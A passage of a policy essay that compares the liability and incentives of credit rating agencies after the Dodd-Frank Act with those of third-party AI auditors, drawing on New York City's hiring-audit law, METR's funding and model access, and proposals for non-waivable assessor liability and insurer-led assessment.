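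Section 932 covered supervision and created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC to examine every recognised agency each year. Agencies had to maintain internal controls over how they followed their own methods, keep salespeople out of rating decisions, and fill at least half of their board seats with independent directors. When an analyst left to work for an issuer, the agency had to check whether the prospect of the job had influenced earlier ratings. The SEC could also suspend or cancel an agency's registration for a whole class of securities if the agency lacked the resources to rate them with integrity. The SEC did not adopt most of the detailed rules until August 2014.

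### July 2010

Section 939G took effect on 22 July, the day after the signing, with no transition period. The agencies could avoid the new liability by withholding consent. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and the smaller DBRS all withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

Companies could still sell ordinary bonds, because no SEC rule required them to print a rating. They could also mention a rating without the agency's consent for some purposes, such as explaining how a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs. Paul, Weiss, a law firm advising issuers that week, called such mentions "issuer disclosure-related ratings information".

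Sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, usually could not leave the rating out. Another SEC rule required them to disclose it in the registration statement if the sale depended on the bonds getting a certain rating, as it normally did. But they could no longer quote the rating without the agency's consent. Ford Credit, the carmaker's lending business, was about to sell $1.08 billion of bonds backed by car loans. On Wednesday 21 July it reportedly pulled the sale, and another issuer reportedly pulled its own.

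Late on Thursday the SEC's staff wrote to Ford Credit that they would not recommend enforcement action against sellers of asset-backed securities that left ratings out of the prospectus. This no-action letter left Section 939G unchanged but waived the disclosure rule, so sellers did not have to quote a rating and no agency had to consent. Ford's sale went ahead that month. Hamilton (2010), on a securities-law blog the following Monday, described the letter as a way to ease the transition and noted that it would expire for offerings that began on or after 24 January 2011.

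The agencies still refused consent in the autumn, and on 23 November SEC staff extended the waiver "pending further notice". The letter announcing the extension, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (SEC, 2010), gives two reasons. Without a waiver, sellers could not offer registered asset-backed securities, and the market was already uncertain. Registration also protected investors in ways unrelated to ratings, so pushing sellers into private deals would have left buyers with less information about the loans.

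The agencies had reason to refuse, because their potential liability was large compared with their fees. If Ford's bonds had lost a tenth of their value, buyers could have claimed up to $108 million. If an agency had earned $1 million for rating the bonds, a 1% chance of paying that claim would have wiped out its fee. The real chance was probably far lower, because bonds backed by car loans are among the safest that agencies rate. But the agencies refused consent for every deal, safe or risky, which suggests that they objected to the precedent and the cost of lawsuits as much as to any particular risk.

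The agencies also lost very little by refusing consent. After the waiver, issuers kept paying for ratings, and investors still saw them in separate sales documents. If the SEC had held firm, an agency that consented might have taken the whole registered market, perhaps for a higher fee, or sellers might have moved to private deals that Section 11 does not cover. The standoff lasted a few days, so nobody knows which would have happened. The episode shows that assessors can defeat a sudden increase in liability by withdrawing together, if a market cannot operate without them and the law allows them to withdraw.

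In March 2011 the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, which had investigated mortgage lending, wrote to the SEC about both letters, objecting to the waiver. It had welcomed the Act for imposing "a duty of competence on credit rating agencies". The waiver was still in place eleven years later, when Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC, on behalf of ten organisations and individuals, to reverse it and hold agencies responsible for false ratings.

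Section 939G remains law, so an agency that let an issuer quote its rating as an expert opinion would face liability under Section 11. The large agencies don't agree to this, and the waiver means issuers don't need them to. The strictest liability in the Act has therefore had almost no chance to affect how agencies rate mortgage bonds.

### Whether ratings became more accurate

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) is the best-known test of the Act's effect. It compared corporate bond ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in the years before July 2010 with those in the two years after. If fear of lawsuits had made the agencies more careful, their ratings should have better distinguished bonds that default from bonds that don't, and prices should have moved more when an agency changed a rating.

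Dimitrov and colleagues found that ratings became less informative after the Dodd-Frank Act raised the agencies' liability. Companies received lower ratings than similar companies had before the Act. The agencies also gave more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for bonds that did not default within a year. Downgrades gave investors less information, as bond and share prices fell less when they were announced. The researchers concluded that higher legal and regulatory costs might make ratings worse.

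Their explanation comes from a model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an honest adviser avoids saying what a biased adviser would say. Suppose investors think there is a 30% chance that an agency is biased toward issuers and rates every bond investment grade, while an honest agency would give that rating to half of all bonds. One investment-grade rating should raise investors' estimate that the agency is biased from 30% to 46% (0.3 ÷ 0.65), and one junk rating should lower it to zero. An honest agency therefore has a reason to rate a borderline bond junk. New liability strengthens that reason, because investors sue over high ratings on bonds that fail but hardly ever over low ratings on bonds that don't. Investors who understand this pay less attention to each downgrade, since it may only reflect caution.

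The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which supports this account over a general tightening of standards. By Becker and Milbourn's reasoning, Moody's and S&P had the most reputation to protect in those industries.

The evidence is weaker on other points. The number of false warnings almost inevitably rises when ratings fall, because only about 4% of junk-rated bonds default in an ordinary year and the other 96% count as false warnings. The drop in price reactions is better evidence, but it could also have other causes. The period before the Act included the worst financial crisis in decades, when any bad news moved prices sharply. Dimitrov and colleagues tested for the effects of the business cycle and still found the pattern, but no test can fully separate the Act's effects from those of the recovery that came with it.

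Section 939A may also explain part of the change. When rules forced banks and funds to sell bonds that fell to junk, a downgrade pushed prices down even if it revealed nothing new. As regulators prepared to drop those rules, price reactions should have shrunk without ratings becoming any less informative. Section 939A can't explain all of the change, because regulators had rewritten few of the rules by 2012.

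The study also covers only corporate bonds, so it cannot show whether the Act made ratings of complicated mortgage products more honest. The agencies' mistakes on those products were the reason for the Act. But Section 933 also applied to corporate ratings, and there the agencies seem to have responded with caution instead of better analysis.

The agencies' caution hurt some borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance*, compared companies with low ratings, for which another downgrade would be costly, with similar unrated companies. After the Dodd-Frank Act, the rated companies cut their borrowing and investment by more, and a shortage of credit did not explain the difference. Generous ratings may have led some of the rated companies to borrow too much, in which case the cut was partly a benefit.

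A more favourable result concerns issuers who bought a third rating as a tiebreaker. Many rules classed a bond by the lower of two ratings or the middle one of three. If S&P rated a company's bond just below investment grade and Moody's rated it just above, the bond counted as junk unless the company paid Fitch for a third rating that was also above the line. *The Game Changer* (2021), a study in the Journal of Banking and Finance, found that companies near the line were less likely to seek a third rating after the Act, and that a third rating had a much weaker effect on the interest they paid. Reducing the regulatory benefit of a favourable rating seems to have discouraged this kind of shopping without anyone having to sue.

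### Whether investors won in court

No investor appears to have won damages from a rating agency by relying on Section 933. Langenbucher writes that the easier pleading standard "turned out to be limited in practice". The agencies paid large sums after 2010, but CalPERS, the Justice Department and the other plaintiffs all sued under older laws.

Section 933 made it easier for investors to begin a fraud case but did little to help them win. They must still prove at trial that the rating was a false or misleading statement, that the agency knew this or was reckless, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Section 933 also doesn't apply to state-law claims such as negligence.

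Even the start of a lawsuit is still difficult for investors, because they have to describe in detail how an agency failed to check the facts its method relied on, and the record of that work is in the agency's files. The Ohio pension funds met the same obstacle. The duty also covers only facts that the agency's own method relies on, so an agency can reduce its exposure by writing a method that relies on fewer facts.

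Few highly rated bonds have failed on the scale of 2007 since the Act, so few investors have had large losses to sue over, which may also explain the lack of suits. If fewer bonds failed because the agencies feared Section 933, the law worked without producing a single judgment. But the findings on corporate ratings do not suggest greater accuracy, and banks had many other reasons to stop selling the worst of the products that had failed. Bradshaw (2021) argues in the Lewis & Clark Law Review that if supervision of the agencies stays ineffective, investors and prosecutors will have to deter misconduct through the courts.

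### The proposal to assign raters

In May 2010 the Senate had voted 64 to 35 for a change closer to the one in Gujarat, an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat from Minnesota. It applied to mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products. A board made up mostly of people from the investment industry would have chosen the agency that first rated each new product, perhaps by lottery or rotation, and would have judged how well the agencies performed. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought further ratings, but at least one rating would have come from an agency the issuer had not picked.

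Negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced the board with a study. The Act required the SEC to examine the idea for two years and then set up an assignment system if it thought one necessary or appropriate. According to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, the staff delivered their report in December 2012. They recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013, but it has not created an assignment system.

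Opponents of having a board assign rating work had serious arguments. An agency guaranteed a share of the work would have had less incentive to do it well. The board would also have had to judge the agencies' accuracy, which is hard for bonds that should almost never default. And investors might have taken an official assignment as a government endorsement, just when Section 939A was meant to reduce their reliance on ratings.

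The Gujarat results, published the same year as the SEC's discussion, partly answer the first objection, but random assignment there came with back-checks that the Senate's board could not have copied. The board might have ended shopping for a first rating, but it would have needed some other penalty to discourage careless work. Congress instead adopted penalties without assignment, so agencies still had a commercial reason to be lenient.

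### The European rule on gross negligence

In 2013, the European Union adopted its own liability rule, Article 35a of its regulation on rating agencies. The rule lets investors and issuers claim damages if an agency intentionally or through gross negligence breaks one of a long list of regulatory requirements and the breach affects a rating. An investor must also have relied on the rating reasonably and with due care.

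Unlike Section 933, Article 35a deals with disclaimers directly. An agency cannot exclude its liability under the article. It can limit the amount in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law allows it, and a limit that fails either test has no legal effect. A cap at the amount an agency can insure would probably be easier to defend than a cap at its fee.

| Rule | Who can sue | What they must show about fault | Effect of a disclaimer | Use so far |
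| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 933 (US, 2010) | Investors alleging securities fraud | At the start, a reckless failure to check the facts; at trial, fraud | Warnings no longer protect ratings as forecasts | No known award |
| Section 939G with Section 11 (US, 2010) | Buyers of registered securities | Nothing; the agency must prove it was careful | Void | None, because agencies withhold consent |
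| Article 35a (EU, 2013) | Investors and issuers | Intent or gross negligence in breaking a listed rule | Exclusions void; reasonable limits allowed | Hardly any cases |

Very few claims under Article 35a have reached court. Nobody can recover damages for a badly wrong rating unless the agency also broke a listed rule, and most of these rules concern matters such as conflicts of interest, record-keeping and disclosure. The claimant must then prove that the breach changed the rating. Under the regulation, judges must consider that investors cannot see inside an agency, but the claimant still bears the burden of proof. National law defines "gross negligence", "damage" and other essential terms, so an investor can't easily predict the result of a claim.

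European regulators have made more use of their own powers. Langenbucher calls the supervisory powers of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which registers the agencies, "potent". ESMA can fine an agency for ordinary negligence, a lower threshold than Article 35a sets for investors. In 2019 it fined three Fitch companies a total of €5.1 million over conflicts of interest involving a shareholder who sat on the boards of companies that Fitch rated.

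### The agencies today

Issuers still pay for most ratings, and the same three agencies still dominate. SEC staff (2025) counted ten registered agencies in a January report. S&P, Moody's and Fitch had 94% of outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, down from 98.8% in 2007, and took 92% of the industry's revenue. In asset-backed securities, their share was only 67%. DBRS had 23%, though partly because it had reclassified some of its ratings, and Kroll (KBRA), an American agency that entered the business after the crisis, had 10%. Kroll ranked first in mortgage securities in 2025, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*. Banks that sell these products can therefore choose among five agencies, which gives them more opportunity to shop for favorable ratings but also means more competition than before the crisis.

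The SEC's examiners check whether an agency follows its own procedures, not whether its ratings are good. A 2006 law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC's staff also issue their own disclaimer, writing that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves.

Within those limits, the examiners still find the conflicts that the Act was meant to remove. At one small agency, a senior employee involved in sales told an analyst that many ratings needed action, and the agency called an unscheduled committee meeting to act on them. The examiners treated this as a prohibited conflict of interest. The agency denied any attempt to influence the ratings, but gave the employee a warning letter and extra training. Examiners also found that a small agency rewarded analysts for producing ratings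 as fast as possible, whatever their quality. In 2022 they found an agency issuing a rating without gathering all the important facts, and two years later it had still not fixed the problem.

The staff report does not name these agencies. It uses labels such as "Small NRSRO #2" (NRSRO is the official term for a recognised agency), and the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) confirms that the SEC does not identify agencies in its examination findings. Investors therefore can't avoid the agency with the pushy salesperson, and it loses no business. In terms of the honesty condition, the examinations make the regulator more likely to discover a fault, but hardly make customers more likely to discover it.

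The SEC does name agencies when it punishes them. In September 2024 it fined six, including the three largest, for failing to preserve electronic messages, as PYMNTS's *SEC Says 6 Credit Rating Agencies Failed to Preserve Electronic Communications* reported. Moody's and S&P paid $20 million each. These messages matter because they are often the only evidence of whether an analyst believed a rating.

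Section 939A does not bind state regulators, and their insurance rules still give rating agencies a regulatory licence. An American insurer must hold more capital against riskier investments, and can often use a rating to show how risky an investment is. Insurers have been buying a lot of private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other lenders that are not banks. Many of these loans have a private rating, which only the issuer and chosen investors see. SEC staff report that Egan-Jones and Kroll issue most of these ratings. Investors who must meet capital rules can want a high rating as much as borrowers do, as Fazeli's study of Egan-Jones had already suggested.

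Insurers held about $350 billion of investments with private ratings at the end of 2023. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators, compared private ratings with its own assessments. Smaller agencies' private ratings were notably higher on average than the association's, according to Financial Times articles that ESMA reproduced in a public response. Kroll dismissed the research as "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch, which had drawn attention to it, of trying to win market share. Private ratings also lack one check that public ratings get, because outside investors and rival agencies cannot compare them with anything.

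In 2013, the SEC used its registration power under the Act to bar Egan-Jones from rating government debt and asset-backed securities. The firm applied to rate them again in 2026. In March, Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that the SEC doubted whether the firm had the money and management "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". That week the SEC also refused to exempt the firm temporarily from a rule against rating any client that provides 10% or more of its revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reported that the dispute began with a client's request for an unusually large number of ratings in November 2025.

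The SEC ruled on the application on 12 August. The next day Egan-Jones (2026) published a response setting out its "path to registration", so it was still waiting for the permission it wanted. The 10% rule limits how much an agency can gain by pleasing one client, and the registration requirement lets the SEC keep an agency out of a market without proving that any particular rating was wrong. Egan-Jones has lost business because of both rules, whereas no agency has lost business because of Section 939G.

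## How far the comparison with rating agencies holds for AI

If AI assurance develops as credit rating did, five things should happen:

1. Assessors will keep their disclaimers even where the law requires the audit.
2. Developers will favour lenient assessors.
3. Verdicts will be most inflated where assessors have few clients and the product is complicated.
4. Courts will protect published verdicts more than private ones.
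5. If lawmakers suddenly raise assessors' liability, assessors will withdraw or hedge.

AI assurance is too new to settle any of these predictions. The best evidence comes from New York City, where the law requires employers to publish audits of their hiring tools, and from the nonprofits that test the most advanced models.

### New York City's hiring audits

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. Some months later, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Eighteen employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the automated hiring tool.

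The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

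Some employers may also have commissioned an audit without publishing it. A poor result could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, and no federal rule protects an employer that publishes one. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, until November 2024. They found 116 in 44 reports by 11 auditors, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, though the law does not cover all such software.

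New York City did little to find out who was breaking its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints from the public, but when the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

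The auditors had even less to fear, because the law places its duties and fines on employers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Some auditors used that freedom badly. The rules allow an auditor to use test data when an employer has too little data of its own. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose applicant scores came from a random number generator, so the results contained no information about the tool. In other reports, the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor reported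 a failure.

Yet in 53% of the audits, at least one group's impact ratio was below 0.8, which federal agencies generally regard as evidence of discrimination. So many low ratios suggest that auditors were not only trying to please their clients. However, auditors had little reason to hide a low ratio, because the client could keep using the tool. Employers with the worst results may also have decided not to publish them.

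The true ratios could be lower than the published ones, because some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9, and it also rejects 50 people who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the tool would have selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if they assumed the worst case for each group, and 28% if they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

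New York's record gives some support to the prediction that disclaimers will survive compulsory audits. The law does not stop an auditor from excluding liability, and it gives job seekers no right to sue. It requires employers to publish useful facts about the audit, but they often leave them out. For example, 86% of the audits omitted the required date when the employer first used the tool.

The EU's AI Act similarly leaves room for disclaimers. It requires notified bodies, such as TÜV in the breast implant cases, to carry insurance for their assessments of high-risk AI systems. Langenbucher concludes that this insurance probably covers claims by the developer but not by injured outsiders. British auditors also added their disclaimers to audits that company law requires. This evidence is about what the laws permit, though, and counting the disclaimers in AI audit reports would be a better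 test.

### Who pays the assessors and who lets them in

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the audited party pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. They grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself scores 0, a second team with the same bosses scores 1, and a separate firm that the company pays scores 2. An auditor scores 3 only if someone else appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access.

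Most commercial AI assessors would score 2. METR is harder to place, because its money comes from donors but it has no enforceable right to see an unreleased model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all volunteered for its study of AI agents inside the companies, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report said otherwise.

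METR's leader, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One of her examples was the free model access that developers provide, sometimes for research unrelated to any evaluation. Another was METR's policy at the time of accepting donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR has since stopped taking money from employees of the leading developers. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Giving up free model access would be much harder, since METR uses the models for its evaluations, research and engineering.

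Nonprofits can also come to depend on a few donors. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists the larger gifts it has received on its *Support us* page. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave it about $22.7 million in October 2026 and more than $34 million in total since April 2025. A funder like this has no product that a harsh assessment could hurt, but an organisation with one dominant donor may be reluctant to publish something that donor would dislike.

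New York's data weakly suggest that companies do not often look for a stricter assessor. Of the 25 audit reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, 13 were followed by another in 2024, almost always from the same auditor. But a company might keep its auditor because the audit was cheap, quick, good or lenient. Supporting the prediction would require evidence that companies leave strict assessors, such as a record of which companies switched after a bad result, and too few audits have been published to provide it.

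Buyers may not know which assessors are strict. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, one of the three busiest auditors in New York, told Fathom for its report *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." Such clients are likely to choose by price, speed or the expected result. Fathom also reports that AI assurance has no independence rules like those in financial auditing, although many assessors have commercial relationships with companies they might assess. Fathom is a nonprofit that drafted model legislation for licensing private verifiers, so it has an interest in showing that the field needs new institutions. But Brown and the other assessors it interviewed were describing weaknesses in their own business.

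The leading developers' choices are some evidence against the prediction. Anthropic widened METR's access only days before METR published its doubts about the company's methods, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with METR a month later. Companies that wanted only favorable evaluations would have chosen another evaluator. A critic that takes no fee is useful to a developer because outsiders are more likely to believe it, but the same developer might choose a more lenient evaluator when it needs a certificate to close a sale.

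Commercial assessors may be weaker, whatever their size. Langenbucher doubts new specialist firms because they have little reputation to lose. Large accounting firms and other established assessors have valuable reputations, though earned in other work, but Langenbucher's concern is that they may also sell consulting services to the companies they audit. Baghai and Becker measured this conflict among Indian rating agencies. Desai, whose firm sells assessments, adds that readers should scrutinise an assessor that helped design the controls it is judging.

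### Few clients and complicated products

Hiring audits have many clients and their main result is a simple ratio, so they resemble ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, on which the agencies' errors were modest. Audits of AI agents are more like ratings of CDOs. Brown told Fathom that an agent can face so many situations that an outside auditor can at best attack it and see what breaks, or test small parts one at a time and infer that the whole is "probably safe".

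Clients also help set the criteria. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that she works with the client to "help define good" in every engagement. In one example she gave, the maker of an AI system in a car worried that it would distract drivers, and her company developed a test for distraction because no standard one existed. Involving the client is sensible because the client knows what the product is for. But a client that helps write the test may steer it away from likely failures, and when every client has its own test, nobody can compare assessors to find out which is easier to pass. The rating agencies' part in designing SIVs raised a similar problem.

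Ghanem and Al-Bander identify another similarity with CDOs, which is that several checks can fail together. Assessors increasingly use AI systems to examine other AI systems, and two systems built on the same underlying model tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose that the system under audit misses a fraction *p* of faults, the auditing system also misses a fraction *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss a fault is

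p² + ρp(1 − p)

If an audit and an earlier check each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 12% do. If it is 1, 20% do, and the audit catches no faults that the earlier check missed.

Adding more auditors with the same blind spots helps very little. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that *n* auditors with correlation ρ are equivalent to only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two. Real correlations may be higher or lower, but the researchers cite a study in which nine AI judges, built on models from seven different families, provided only about two independent votes. A buyer who sees two certificates for the same agent should therefore ask whether both assessors used the same AI tools, just as investors should have doubted that two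 AAA ratings on a CDO were independent checks.

Nobody can yet measure whether verdicts on complicated AI products are inflated, because that would require knowing which certified systems later failed. METR's criticism of the leading developers is only weak evidence against the prediction of inflated verdicts. Those developers are few and their products are extremely complicated, but METR takes no fees, so a paid assessor might behave differently. Commercial certificates for AI agents would be a better test, but they are new. AIUC-1, for example, has existed only since 2025.

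### Published verdicts and sudden liability

No court appears to have decided whether an AI assessor's verdict is a protected opinion, so the prediction about published verdicts rests on the rating cases. It applies mainly to the United States, since the courts that found against S&P in Australia and TÜV in France had no First Amendment to apply.

American companies already have reasons to keep their harshest assessments private. After the comptroller's review, DLA Piper suggested that employers consider hiring outside lawyers for a "privileged review" of their bias audits, to fix gaps before they became legal liabilities. Opponents in a lawsuit usually can't obtain privileged material. The advice is reasonable, but an employer that follows it will have a candid private assessment and a public one that may look better. Strong legal protection for published verdicts is of limited use to readers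 if the company publishes only the milder assessment.

No legislature has suddenly made AI assessors liable to outsiders, so the prediction that they would withdraw or hedge is also untested. Assessors do expect something like this. Fathom reports that nobody knows who would be liable if a system passed an assessment and then caused harm, and that this open-ended risk discourages firms from entering the business. Brown wants insurance designed for AI assessors, and Chowdhury wants legal protection for independent evaluators. Both would benefit from these changes, but their worry resembles the one that led rating agencies to refuse consent in 2010.

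Langenbucher expects assessors under strict liability, who would pay for harm even if they had been careful, to recommend more precautions than the risk justifies. She also discusses a problem with fees. Suppose ten vendors want certificates and one is hiding a flaw that will cost the assessor $5 million in damages. The assessor can't tell which vendor it is, so it adds $500,000 to every fee. If a certificate is worth only $400,000 to four of the honest vendors, they leave, and the surcharge on the remaining six rises to about $833,000. More honest vendors may then leave, while the one with the flaw has a strong reason to stay. Legal scholars disagree about how often this would happen, and an assessor that can detect flaws by testing can avoid much of it.

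If AI assessors did withdraw, the disruption would probably be smaller than it was for Ford Credit and the SEC. Most AI developers can sell their products without a certificate, and Langenbucher notes that compulsory outside audits are still rare. New York City requires them for hiring tools, and the EU requires them for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the developer has not fully applied official standards. Elsewhere, regulators might therefore feel no pressure to bring the assessors back.

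### Where AI assurance has advantages over credit rating

Some AI assessors, including nonprofits such as METR and Transluce and some government bodies, do not need fees from the companies they examine. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, and under the EU's AI Act a public authority replaces the private certifier when police, immigration or asylum authorities put certain AI systems into service. Public bodies do not compete for contracts from developers, though they can come under political pressure.

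AI certificates also have much less influence over investment than AAA ratings had, because they do not yet have a regulatory licence. They could still gain similar influence. Langenbucher expects investors and customers to demand outside checks, and insurers may do so too. She also notes that a developer facing a product liability claim in the EU could use an assessor's documentation to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. A developer might then want a certificate for its value in court, even if it doubted the assessor's judgement.

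Outsiders can also repeat some of the tests. Gerchick and colleagues published a dataset of the New York audits, along with their code, so anyone can check their calculations. The comptroller's staff needed only the published summaries to find problems that the city had missed, but they could not check whether the auditors' data were accurate.

### Where AI assurance is worse off

When a company fails to pay its bondholders, the failure and its date are public. An unfair hiring tool may never fail visibly, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection and may not know that software was involved. An AI agent may leak data months after its assessment, following several updates, and investigators would have to work out whether the fault existed when the assessor tested it. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that much of the evidence, such as activity logs, comes from the system under audit or its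 provider, either of which might be able to alter it.

AI assessors also have no long record by which readers could judge them, whereas rating agencies can compare decades of grades with defaults. In New York, some employers or auditors posted the 2024 audit at the same web address as the 2023 one, erasing the earlier result, and few reports gave a version number that would show whether the tool had changed.

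Even a complete record would take years to become useful. Suppose an assessor claims that only 1% of the systems it certifies will have a serious failure, but the true figure is 3%. Among 100 certified systems, about three would fail. Three or more failures would happen about 8% of the time even if the claim were true, so the assessor could plausibly blame bad luck. Among 1,000 systems, about 30 would fail instead of the expected 10, and bad luck would no longer be a credible excuse. Gerchick and colleagues found only 116 New York audits in total in 16 months.

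Standards are also less settled in AI than in finance. Langenbucher contrasts "fairness", whose meaning AI researchers dispute, with "materiality", which financial auditors have long used in an agreed way. Even the simple ratio in New York's law caused confusion. It compares each group with the most successful group, so it should never be above 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to count. The gap between what the public thinks an assessor checked and what the assessor did check is therefore likely to be wider in AI than in financial auditing.

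The people an AI system puts at risk often have no influence over its purchase. Some writers defend private certifiers by pointing to Underwriters Laboratories, which takes fees from manufacturers and is still widely trusted. Weil answers that this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it would injure, so manufacturers need a certificate that buyers believe in. Much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who neither bought nor used the system. Job applicants are in a similar position, because the employer chooses the tool. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and gives New York's law as an example of a system that seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

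| Prediction | Evidence so far | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaimers survive compulsory audits | New York's law leaves auditors free to exclude liability; the insurance that the EU requires probably does not protect outsiders | Probably right, on indirect evidence |
| Developers favour lenient assessors | Audited companies usually choose and pay, and New York employers rarely changed auditor; but Anthropic and OpenAI gave access to METR, a critic that takes no fee | Plausible for paid assessors; mostly wrong so far for METR |
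| Inflation is worst with few clients and complicated products | Clients help to set the criteria for complicated systems, and AI tools used as auditors can share blind spots; no data on later failures | Untested |
| Courts protect published verdicts more | American rating cases, but apparently no ruling on an AI assessor | Likely in the United States, doubtful elsewhere |
| A sudden rise in liability makes assessors withdraw or hedge | Assessors say that unclear liability discourages entry; no lawmaker has tried a sudden increase | Plausible but untested |

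## Ways to give AI assessors something to lose

The honesty condition compares what an assessor gains from a lenient verdict with what it would likely lose if that leniency were exposed. Reformers have proposed changes to every part of this comparison. The most direct proposal is to restore the liability for damages that disclaimers remove.

### Liability that a contract cannot waive

A legislature could make assessors liable for careless assessments and void any contract term or notice that excludes this liability. It could also cap the liability so that firms could insure against the worst case. Germany treats financial auditors roughly this way. A careless auditor owes damages to the company it audits, up to a statutory cap, and the two cannot agree on a lower limit. After the fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company, parliament raised the cap for ordinary negligence at listed companies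 from €4 million to €16 million. As Langenbucher recounts, it also removed the caps for gross negligence, but it gave investors no right to sue.

Some scholars, including Partnoy, would go further and make gatekeepers strictly liable, usually with a cap. Courts would then not have to decide whether a gatekeeper had been careful. Langenbucher thinks this is a bad fit for AI. The usual economic argument for strict liability is that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. An AI assessor typically answers a narrow question, such as whether a tool is biased, and sees only part of the model and its data, so the developer can usually prevent the harm at lower cost. AI laws are also new and vague, which makes lawsuits hard to predict and insurance against them expensive. Many of an assessor's findings are forecasts, which people will later judge by benchmarks that did not exist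 at the time of the assessment.

These objections are weaker against liability for negligence, because an assessor that had worked carefully would owe nothing. If standards were vague, a careful firm still could not be sure that a court would agree it had been careful. A statute could reduce that uncertainty by making liability depend mainly on whether the assessor did what it reported doing. A court could find that a firm ran only a fraction of its planned tests and did not disclose this, even without a settled science of AI safety.

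For the established firm in the earlier example, with $20 million of future business at stake, honesty is more profitable only if exposure also brings more than $20 million in damages, or more than $40 million if only half of exposures lead to an award. A cap at the firm's $1 million fee is far too low, and a cap like Germany's might also be too low. The size of the cap makes little difference to the start-up, which has only $5 million to lose.

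Assessors can also refuse to accept liability, as the rating agencies did in 2010. Their refusal would disrupt little while most AI audits are voluntary, but from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. If every qualified firm refused, those developers could not comply, and the state would face the same choice the SEC did. A legislature that wants assessors to be liable would do better to introduce liability before audits become compulsory, or to start with a low cap and raise it as insurers learn to price the risk.

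### An insurer in the assessor's place

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that developers' insurers do the assessing. The government would require developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance and would check that insurers could pay claims. It would not have to judge which models are safe, because insurers would do that when setting prices and conditions. Insurers could hire the same specialists as any assessor, or pay an outside evaluator that would answer to a company with its own money at risk.

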